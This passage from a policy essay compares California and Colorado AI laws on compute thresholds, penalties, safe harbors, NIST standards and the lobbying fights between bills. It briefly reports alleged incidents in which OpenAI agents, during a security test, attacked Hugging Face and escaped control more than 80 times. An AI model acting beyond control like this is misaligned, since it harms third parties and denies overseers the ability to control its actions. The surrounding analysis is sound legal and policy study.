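3. Size is a poor guide to risk, because small specialised models can be dangerous and large ones often do harmless work.
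4. The law should therefore follow a system's use and not its size.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second holds for discrimination, because Alder cannot discriminate against Maria until someone uses it to judge her.

The second step is much less convincing for critical harms. If Alder can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, it has that ability as soon as its training ends, and thieves could copy its weights before the developer has any customers. Early drafts of SB 1047 reflected this by targeting a model's "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the term meant that a catastrophe would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to the model.

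Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use come too late once a developer has built an unsafe system, because nobody can enforce them on its users or on the system itself. Yoshua Bengio, whom Kohler quotes, similarly called terms of service that forbid illegal activity "a trivial box-checking exercise".

A month before the veto, eight organisations took Newsom's side of this question in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), published by R Street, a free-market think tank. They objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and preferred laws that punish bad actors directly. They also pointed out that nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it counts equally against any rule on catastrophes, including one that regulates use.

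Newsom's third step is largely correct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that systems trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities even if they score poorly on general tests. A small model trained on data about toxins could be one such system, and SB 1047 would have missed it. But a rule based on use might have missed it too, unless the model's developer announced a dangerous purpose.

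The conclusion still does not follow, because SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to test their models, not as its final measure of danger. Those developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, a standard close to the evaluation of actual risks that Newsom wanted.

Testing every model for critical harm would be impractical, so someone has to choose which models to test. Compute can serve as a first filter, although the Assembly privacy committee foresaw that it would include some safe large models and miss some dangerous small ones. The state will need another rule for dangerous small models.

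The cost threshold was a weaker part of the filter. The eight organisations pointed out that cloud customers negotiate prices and discounts, which makes an "average market price" hard to establish. A developer that spent about $100 million could therefore have been unsure whether the bill applied, but one that spent $300 million would have known that it did.

### Whether training compute still tracks capability

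A first filter has to sort models at least roughly by what they can do. Research from 2026 suggests that training compute no longer does this as well as it used to.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. Developers can now get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, having it attempt a problem many times, or connecting it to tools and memory. They can also compress capable models to run on ordinary computers. Ansari suggests, with illustrative numbers rather than measurements, that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work on each answer. But none of the threshold rules that Ansari compares, including the EU's AI Act, imposes duties based on the computing a model uses after training.

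*Frontier AI Auditing* is more moderate. It still considers the computing used in a model's initial training important, but finds that two other factors have become relatively more important: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computing a model uses when it runs. SB 1047 would probably have counted reinforcement learning, since it is training, but not the computing used to run the model. Its rules on added tools and software applied only to covered models, so a smaller model with the same additions would have been exempt.

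Training also becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over two years, that is a factor of 9 to 3,600, so a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in September 2024 would have needed between about 3 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by September 2026. The range is so wide that a regulator would struggle to choose a new threshold.

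Lowering SB 1047's compute threshold would not have solved the problem, because only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum training cost. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the later model would cost only $11 million to train, even at the slow end of the range.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies spend more. The research group Epoch AI projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Many of those would probably be well behind the best models of their time, so the threshold could stop singling out the most advanced models while still missing some dangerous ones that fall below it.

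Compute is still a useful measure for regulators, because leading developers keep buying more of it. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). This spending is only indirect evidence about training, since a company also needs computers to serve its customers. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That is consistent with Ansari's view that what happens after training matters more than it used to.

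Even Ansari would keep training thresholds as "a useful pre-screen". The evidence supports combining tests of what models can do with a threshold that officials can lower as training becomes cheaper. SB 1047 included such tests, but capable models would have fallen below its $100 million minimum as training costs dropped.

### Whether decision bills cover ordinary software

Opponents of the decision bills complained that rules meant for AI would cover everyday software, and the complaint had some basis in the definitions. Colorado's act applied to any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, if the output could alter a consequential decision. The final version of AB 2930 also covered scores derived from "statistical modeling" or "data analytics", which employers used long before modern AI.

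If a manager hiring sales staff at a company with 80 employees averages interview scores on a calculator, neither Colorado's act nor AB 2930 would apply. If she writes a spreadsheet formula that gives points for experience, Colorado's act probably would not apply, because the formula involves no inference, but AB 2930 might. If she fits a statistical model to past employees' sales and uses it to rank applicants, both probably would apply.

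Covering that last spreadsheet is reasonable. If most of the successful employees were men, a simple model could reproduce the pattern, as Amazon's recruiting tool did. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* excluded Black workers without any software. The company's better objection is the cost of writing an impact assessment every year for one spreadsheet.

Lists of exempt technologies did little to fix this. Colorado's list stopped applying once a technology was a substantial factor in a decision. AB 2930 had the opposite problem because it exempted all cybersecurity technology, including software that detects fraud or deception. In July 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested adding Colorado's condition to prevent loopholes, but the final text did not include it, so an employer could have argued that software that rejects applicants for suspected lies on their résumés was exempt.

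BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies, suggested a different limit for Colorado's act, under which "high-risk" would cover only systems whose intended purpose was to make consequential decisions. This would have exempted spreadsheets and most office software. If the developer's intention determined a system's purpose, it would also have exempted a general-purpose chatbot that a recruiter used to pick the best ten of 200 résumés. The other 190 applicants would have lost their rights to a notice and an appeal, even though the chatbot had in effect rejected them.

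Excessive scope is a bigger problem for decision bills than for SB 1047. By Epoch AI's projection, only about ten models would have passed SB 1047's compute threshold by 2026, while a decision bill can affect every employer that ranks applicants with software. Matching the duties to the number of people affected would be a better solution than narrowing the definition. AB 2930 did this only for the smallest deployers, which were exempt from impact assessments if they affected fewer than 1,000 people a year. If the legislature had applied the same limit to somewhat larger employers, the 80-person company could have skipped the assessment and still told applicants about its spreadsheet.

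## Enforcement, safe harbors and voluntary standards

Each of the five main bills left enforcement to one public office, and none gave the public a new right to sue over a violation. They differed more in how large the penalties could be and whether a company had time to fix a violation first.

| Bill | Who could enforce it | When | Maximum civil penalty | Time to fix a violation | Who else could sue |
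|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Attorney general | After any violation, but developers mostly faced penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | None | Employees, for a temporary court order against retaliation |
| SB 24-205 | Attorney general | After any violation | $20,000 for each consumer or transaction | None, but fixing a violation could be a defence | Nobody |
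| AB 2930 | Civil Rights Department | After any violation, with penalties only for discrimination | $25,000 per violation | 45 days before a suit for a court order | Nobody |
| SB 53 | Attorney general | After a violation by a large developer | $1 million per violation | None | Employees, over retaliation |
| SB 26-189 | Attorney general | After a notice period, if a fix is possible | $20,000 for each consumer or transaction | 60 days, until 2030 | Nobody |

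### Who could go to court

Both Colorado laws treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. District attorneys and individual consumers can normally enforce that act, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch, but the AI laws bar both from enforcing them. An April 2024 committee amendment to SB 24-205 still gave district attorneys a role in enforcement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's text.

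An early summary of the bill on Colorado Capitol Watch, a bill-tracking site, also described a *right to cure*, a period in which a company can fix a violation before the state takes it to court. The signed act had no such period, but the legislature added one in 2026 with SB 26-189. The attorney general must now send a notice and wait 60 days before suing if he thinks a cure is possible. For example, a company that failed to explain its decisions to 1,000 rejected applicants could send them explanations within that time and pay nothing.

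The cure period helps a ten-person company that has never heard of the law. It also gives larger companies a reason to do little until they receive a notice, and the attorney general's office may not send many, since it received new funding for less than half a position. The Colorado General Assembly limited this problem by letting the attorney general skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. From 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies missed them.

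AB 2930's 45-day cure period would have applied only when the Civil Rights Department sought a court order, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters. The department could have sought money only for violations that involved discrimination, so an employer that only failed to notify applicants would not have faced a fine.

In the two frontier bills, the exceptions for employees cover whistleblowers. Under SB 53, a safety employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. This heavy burden on the employer makes her right to sue the strongest in any of the five measures.

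### What a violation could cost

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a developer's first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model, and for a later violation at 30%. For a model that took $150 million of computing to train, the caps would have been $15 million and $45 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which the cap did not limit. After a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, those could have been far larger than the penalty.

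SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. If a developer had unreasonably arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying, a court could have held its affiliates liable too.

These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped its yearly audit but caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the audit but not to impose the 10% penalty. Anthropic had worried about enforcement before any harm occurred, but this limit made that power weaker than it sounded. Auditors and operators of computing clusters faced smaller fines, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

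Colorado's penalties depend on how many people a violation affects. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil penalties* sets a general maximum of $20,000 per violation and counts a separate violation "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved". The National Law Review reports the same maximum for SB 26-189. A company that withheld explanations from 1,000 rejected applicants, and did not cure the violation, could therefore owe up to $20 million. The maximum for a first violation of SB 1047 is $15 million, which Colorado's maximum would reach at 750 applicants.

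The total used to be much lower. The section's 2018 version, Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil penalties* (2018), set a maximum of $2,000 per violation and capped any related series of violations at $500,000, so the same company would have owed at most $500,000. A court could award far less than any of these maximums.

It is less clear how a court would count a violation that concerns a document, such as a missing impact assessment under the 2024 act. The attorney general could argue that the violation involved everyone the software had scored, while the company could argue that it committed only one violation by failing to write one report. The question matters less under the 2026 act because deployers now owe most of their duties to individuals. But a company that neither notified an applicant nor explained its decision might have committed two violations against the same person.

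Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

SB 53 can still be stricter than SB 1047 on violations that harm nobody. If a developer skips a test it promised in its published framework and nothing goes wrong, it may owe up to $1 million under SB 53. Under SB 1047, it would probably have faced only a court order. However, SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $200 million must report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

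### The first accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

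California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July security test in which about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The article does not mention a claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

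SB 53's definitions may explain why Bonta used older laws. The reported damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems and data, but SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. SB 1047 might have required a report even though nobody was hurt.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misled customers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost the company much more.

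### How the laws use outside standards

A *safe harbor* fully or partly protects a company from liability if it follows a stated standard or procedure. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon told clients in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* that SB 24-205 had "strong safe harbors". These were a presumption and a defence.

A company that complied with the act's specific duties and the attorney general's rules would have gained a *rebuttable presumption* that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could still have won, but only with evidence that the company had been careless despite complying.

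A company that broke the act could also have defended itself by proving that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, an internal review or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It would also have had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Colorado General Assembly named the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) together with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. A company could instead have used an equivalent framework or one the attorney general had approved.

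Suppose the Denver delivery company had discovered in an internal review that its software had unlawfully screened out older applicants. If it had replaced the software, reconsidered the people it rejected and could show that it followed both standards, it would have had a good defence against the state's penalties. But Maria could still have sued under the older discrimination laws, because neither the presumption nor the defence applied to private lawsuits.

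The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) also listed a safe harbor that let a company use a similar impact assessment it had already written for another law instead of writing a second one for Colorado.

SB 1047 offered developers much less protection. They would have had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies, but following that guidance did not create a presumption of reasonable care. The factors a court would have considered, such as how a developer's safety protocol compared with its competitors', were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer that matched all its competitors could therefore still have lost in court if the whole industry was careless.

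SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its own framework, and penalises it for breaking that framework. If NIST recommends a test and the company never promises to run it, skipping the test does not violate the act. The Office of Emergency Services may also approve a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then complies with both.

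Colorado's 2026 act removed the presumption, the defence and the references to NIST. Because the law no longer requires reasonable care or a risk programme, companies have less need for protection. Under the act, compliance is no defence to violating any other law.

### What NIST's framework asks for

NIST wrote its voluntary framework for organisations of any size that build or use AI. It groups their work into four functions:

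- *Govern*: decide who is responsible for AI risks and what policies they must follow.
- *Map*: describe what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- *Measure*: choose ways to test for those risks and track the results.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and keep monitoring the system.

The framework also describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, reliability, privacy and fairness, and notes that these can conflict. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, and NIST does not certify that a company has followed it.

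Suppose the delivery company's software advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. Under the framework, the company should look for such a gap, measure it, assign someone to deal with it and record what that person decides. If that person decides that the software predicts performance well enough to justify the gap, the framework sets no numerical threshold that would rule out that decision. A court applying discrimination law might still reject the justification.

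The same is true of catastrophic risks. A developer could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, record the results, add safeguards and release it. The framework does not specify which test result should stop the release, and a test can miss a danger that a determined user later finds. Following the framework is evidence that a company has looked for problems, but not that it looked well or that the system is safe.

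Under ISO/IEC 42001, an independent body can certify that a company has a working AI management system, but the certificate does not show that a particular hiring tool is fair.

Colorado's defence had another weakness because it referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework. This would have kept the law current without a new vote, but it also let a federal agency change the terms of a state defence. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. That revision could have made the framework less useful in a law against discrimination.

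### The case for safe harbors and the case against

The best argument for a safe harbor is that without one, companies may avoid looking for problems. If an employer compares its results for men and women and finds a gap, the comparison could become evidence against it, a risk it could avoid by never checking. Colorado's defence reduced this risk for employers that checked and fixed what they found. This was especially useful because the act also required companies to report their own discrimination to the attorney general.

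Safe harbors also make vague duties easier to plan for. A company with 80 employees can learn very little from the phrase "reasonable care" about what it has to do. A recognised framework gives it a list of tasks that it can use in several states. Experts can also revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The main argument against safe harbors tied to voluntary standards is that companies may do the paperwork and neglect the result. Colorado's unions had complained that the 2024 act relied too much on self-regulation, and a framework that lets each company set its own tolerance for risk adds to that problem. Once a company has protection, it has less reason to pay for a better test than the standard requires. Large companies can also send staff to help write the standards, while tenants and job applicants rarely can.

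If a careful company's software still unlawfully rejects 1,000 people, a full safe harbor would also leave those people without compensation. It is hard to see why they should bear the loss when the company chose the software and benefited from it.

These objections apply much more strongly to some safe harbors than to others. Colorado's defence required the company to fix the violation, put the burden of proof on the company and did not affect private lawsuits. The state gave up some penalties in exchange for more testing, which seems reasonable. A rule that blocked victims' lawsuits because a company held a certificate would be much harder to justify, particularly if the certificate covered only the company's procedures.

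### What SB 813 adds

An earlier version of California's SB 813, another bill by Senator McNerney, would have let private organisations certify AI systems and given developers of certified models a legal presumption in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI.

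Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency. *Independent verification organizations* will assess AI systems and models. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify the safety standards. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own rules on independence and integrity.

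The new law partly makes up for the removal of mandatory audits from SB 53. Large developers must already disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks, so they could now cite a review by an organisation that met the state's requirements. The public would have better reason to trust that review than the developer's own summary.

The developers most in need of outside review may be the least likely to volunteer for it. If passing a review brings no legal protection, a company's reasons to pay for one are mostly commercial, such as reassuring customers or insurers. A reviewer paid by the company it reviews also has a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and many securities with top ratings later failed. SB 813's independence rules will have to prevent developers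 from shopping for the most lenient reviewer.

A review's value will also depend on what the reviewer examines. Confirming that the delivery company has a risk policy and a trained manager could miss the gap between men and women, while running the software on last year's applications and comparing the scores would probably reveal it.

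## How the fight over one kind of bill affected the other

The table shows where twelve organisations stood in 2024 on SB 1047, AB 2930 and Colorado's SB 24-205. Some organisations marked "unknown" may have taken a position, because trade associations often sign a coalition's letter without appearing on a committee's list.

| Organisation | SB 1047 | AB 2930 | SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Support | Unknown |
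| TechEquity | Support | Support | Unknown |
| Consumer Reports | Unknown | Support | Support |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Unknown | Support | Unknown, though one of its experts gave the signed law guarded approval |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Support if amended | Oppose | Unknown |
| Google | Oppose | Oppose | Sought amendments |
| Workday | Unknown | Support in February, unknown by July | Unknown before passage, praised it after signing |
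| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose | Unknown |
| TechNet | Oppose | Unknown | Wanted major changes |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Oppose | Unknown, but opposed Connecticut's version |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Oppose | Oppose | Wanted major changes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Unknown | Oppose |

None of the twelve organizations opposed SB 1047 and supported a decision bill. Economic Security California Action and TechEquity backed both California bills, while Google and three trade associations opposed both. Only EFF leaned towards one kind of bill and opposed the other, and its proposed changes would have removed most of SB 1047. The two campaigns shared more opponents than supporters, but that alone does not show that one fight affected the other.

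### Whether opponents really wanted rules on uses

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 did not target AI's "high-risk applications", but it also opposed AB 2930, which would have regulated some of them.

The industry says it wanted both states to enforce existing laws against harmful conduct, with or without AI. After the veto of SB 1047, CalChamber (2024) called for "robust enforcement and monitoring of already-illegal uses of AI", saying the law already prohibited many of the worst cases. In Colorado, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), from sixteen groups, told Polis that employment and anti-discrimination laws protected people whatever technology a company used. Four of those groups (TechNet, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress and the Association of National Advertisers) were also on California's June 2024 list of SB 1047 opponents.

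CalChamber's positions on other bills support this account. In its October summary of the year's legislation, CalChamber (2024) supported a bill that made it a crime to create child sexual abuse material with AI. It opposed limits on training AI with children's data, partly because the bill "regulates the technology itself", much the same complaint it had made about SB 1047. It opposed a bill on pricing algorithms because price-fixing was already illegal. It even sponsored a modest workplace technology bill, AB 2568, which would have required employers with at least 250 employees in California to tell those employees about electronic monitoring. The bill never left the Assembly privacy committee.

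The Consumer Technology Association was consistent too, since it wanted AB 2930 to cover only the riskiest uses. Google said it could accept a law requiring impact assessments.

So the opponents did not contradict themselves in principle. But the phrase "high-risk applications" was misleading if CalChamber did not want new rules for hiring or lending software. None of the privacy and technology bills it supported in 2024 required companies to test such software for discrimination.

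At SB 1047's hearing on June 18, Assemblymember Josh Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would be for different uses of AI. The scientist from the San Diego weather company pointed to existing laws on cybersecurity, fraud and impersonation, according to the transcript on CalMatters. Neither opposition witness suggested a bill like AB 2930, even though its author was chairing the hearing.

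Fortune (2024) reported in May that some founders of small AI companies in Colorado agreed algorithmic discrimination was a serious problem but proposed strengthening the existing anti-discrimination laws instead. California's Civil Rights Council did something similar in 2025, when it spelled out how employment law applies to automated tools.

This first link looks like a coincidence. The business groups applied the same general preference to both bills, and there is no sign that they opposed either bill because of the other. Newsom called for attention to high-risk settings when he vetoed SB 1047, but AB 2930 had died four weeks earlier. A year later he also vetoed SB 7, a bill about one such setting, because he thought it was too broad.

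### Whether SB 1047 drew attention away from AB 2930

SB 1047 was much more famous than AB 2930. Fortune (2024) reported on August 26 that lawmakers were considering dozens of AI bills, but that SB 1047 had "captured national attention" because of loud opposition from Silicon Valley. That attention could have helped AB 2930 by distracting its opponents, or hurt it by distracting the people who might have saved it.

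SB 1047 probably did not distract many opponents of AB 2930. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis for SB 1047's June 18 hearing lists 21 opponents, including two that would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended. Two weeks later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 26 opponents of AB 2930. Only the Consumer Technology Association and California Life Sciences are on both lists. The true overlap was larger, because the Senate list omits CalChamber, but most of the opponents on that list were banks, insurers, hospitals and their associations, which had much less at stake in SB 1047.

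CalChamber had to fight both bills. Its October summary, which ranks bills by priority within each subject, puts SB 1047 first and AB 2930 second among about thirty bills on privacy and cybersecurity. The ranking does not suggest that CalChamber neglected AB 2930, though CalChamber compiled it after both fights had ended.

Lobbying disclosures cannot settle the question. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total spending each quarter and name the bills they lobbied on, but not to divide the spending between bills. If a company reported $200,000 and named ten bills, it could have spent nearly all of it on one. Colorado's entries for SB 24-205 show which clients supported or opposed the bill, but not whether money decided the outcome. Rodriguez thought it did, according to the Kiowa County Press article *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark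 2024 AI law, sponsor says*.

There is better evidence that SB 1047 took up legislators' time. Bauer-Kahan said at the June hearing that her committee's staff had been sending emails about it "long into the night", and the vice chair, Joe Patterson, complained that he had not had time to hear from everyone affected. Even so, within a week Bauer-Kahan had published broad amendments to her own bill, AB 2930, which persuaded several groups to support it fully.

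The two bills also kept reaching important votes on the same day, mostly because the legislature's deadlines apply to every bill. On April 23 one committee passed AB 2930 by 9–2 and another passed SB 1047 by 11–0, according to Covington's *Colorado Becomes the First State to Pass Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2024). On July 2 each bill was before the other house's judiciary committee, and SB 1047 passed by 9–1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Both came off the suspense file on August 15. The two appropriations committees had about 40 AI bills moving towards final votes that August, and Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) says AB 2930 was narrowed to reduce costs.

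SB 1047 did not compete with AB 2930 for time on the last night of the session. Senator Umberg moved AB 2930 to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on August 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). SB 1047 had received its final vote two days earlier. Both bills saw action on August 28, but in different houses, with the Assembly voting on SB 1047 and the Senate amending AB 2930.

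According to a CalMatters report carried in KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment, where two state agencies were already writing rules. That reason is unrelated to SB 1047. The late amendments suggest that she had not given up on August 15. She may have kept negotiating for two weeks and then decided that the remaining bill was not worth passing, though the report does not say so.

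SB 1047 probably did not cause AB 2930's failure in 2024, though it may have drawn some publicity away from the bill. Similar bills also stalled in the years before and after. AB 331 stalled in 2023, before Wiener had introduced SB 1047. In 2025, AB 1018 failed to reach a final vote even though that year's frontier bill, SB 53, had only nine listed opponents. Bloomberg Government attributed AB 1018's failure partly to the technology industry's concerns about the bill itself. The sample is small and the bills differed, but this record suggests that decision bills could fail without a major fight over a frontier bill.

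### What passed between California and Colorado

Decision bills influenced one another. Zweifel-Keegan traces AB 2930 and related bills in other states to California's AB 331, and Bloomberg Law reported in 2024 that Bauer-Kahan's efforts had helped inspire Colorado's law. Colorado's text could still have come through Connecticut, with some influence from Workday's draft, but these accounts make it harder to say whose idea came first.

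The sponsors also worked together openly. In April 2024, lawmakers from states including Colorado, Connecticut and Texas jointly defended their bills, which Fortune (2024) said faced "headwinds from every direction". Maroney's group eventually included lawmakers from 45 states and produced a model bill, one of the sources for Virginia's HB 2094, according to the National Law Review.

Colorado's law then changed AB 2930. The Colorado law required a company that withheld information as a trade secret to say so and explain why. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed to this rule in July 2024, and Bauer-Kahan agreed to add a similar one to her bill. This is the clearest case of cause and effect in either campaign, because the staff's analysis named the source of the idea and recorded her agreement. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to narrow the Colorado law less than three weeks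 earlier, but the analysis does not mention that promise.

Opponents also cited one state's difficulties when arguing against regulation in another. The sixteen business groups told Polis that Connecticut's failure to pass its bill had put Colorado "at a unique disadvantage", and quoted Governor Lamont's warning against one state acting alone. Texas critics attacked HB 1709 for resembling the Colorado law, though they objected more to that law's Democratic origins than to the difficulty of implementing it.

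An effect of California's choices on Colorado after 2024 is harder to find. In their June letter, published by the State of Colorado (2024), Polis and his colleagues promised to align their definition of AI with federal measures and with "states with substantial technology sectors". They did not name California, but it was the obvious candidate. If AB 2930 had become law, Colorado could have copied its definitions or delayed its own act to match it. When the bill died, Colorado had no broad California law to follow. That may have made Colorado's position more uncomfortable, but Rodriguez blamed the 2026 replacement of his law on money and the Trump administration's decision "to go a different direction on regulating AI".

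The SB 1047 veto also had no documented effect on bills on automated decisions. The National Law Review mentioned that veto alongside Governor Youngkin's veto of Virginia's bill, and both governors worried about innovation. But Youngkin's main complaint was the burden on small firms, which SB 1047 had mostly exempted, so he did not need Newsom's example to reach his conclusion.

Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, and Bauer-Kahan removed the impact assessments from AB 1018 that August. The resulting texts were so similar that one may have influenced the other, but they may also have had a common cause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* describes a broader move among states from required anti-bias measures to disclosure, and attributes it partly to the White House's efforts to override state AI laws.

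The dispute over Colorado's law could most plausibly have hurt frontier bills through federal efforts to limit state AI regulation. Polis publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, while Weiser and other attorneys general opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A moratorium that broad would have threatened SB 53 as well as Colorado's act, but the Senate rejected it in July 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. President Trump later singled out Colorado's law in an executive order directed at state AI laws generally.

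### The lawmakers who handled both kinds of bill

Bauer-Kahan was the strongest personal connection between the campaigns. As chair of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, she oversaw the June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and then voted for the bill, according to the committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). She told the hearing that she and Wiener had discussed an argument she used for her own bill, which was that many of CalChamber's members already carried out risk assessments. She thought it was reasonable to ask the same of companies whose models might cause a catastrophe.

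Her committee added outside audits to SB 1047 in June 2024, but she left them out of AB 2930, even though that bill's supporters had asked for independent auditors in April. She included outside audits in AB 1018 the following year. She may have taken the idea from SB 1047, or she may have accepted her supporters' request a year late, independently of SB 1047.

Umberg's Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 in April 2024 and AB 2930 in July. Its staff reused several pages of background in the two analyses, including long passages from the federal risk framework and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In the SB 1047 analysis, they also proposed a definition of AI for the bill, which they hoped would begin to make different laws consistent. Bauer-Kahan had a separate bill, AB 2885, to set one definition across California's codes. The shared committees therefore somewhat influenced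 the wording of AI bills, though a common definition would not have settled who had to comply or what they had to do.

There is no evidence that Bauer-Kahan and Umberg traded support for one bill for support for the other, and the order of events does not suggest it. Bauer-Kahan voted for SB 1047 in June and Umberg voted for AB 2930 in July, but the deepest cut to AB 2930 came in August from the Senate Appropriations Committee, which neither of them chaired. Umberg's request to shelve AB 2930 on August 31 does not necessarily mean that he opposed it.

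Wiener made the same request for AB 1018 in September 2025, and he had pointed to AB 2930 in 2024 when critics accused him of ignoring discrimination. Bauer-Kahan's committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, and in December 2026 she introduced her own frontier bill, AB 1. Wiener and Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's two main AI bills of 2024, seem to have regarded each other as allies.
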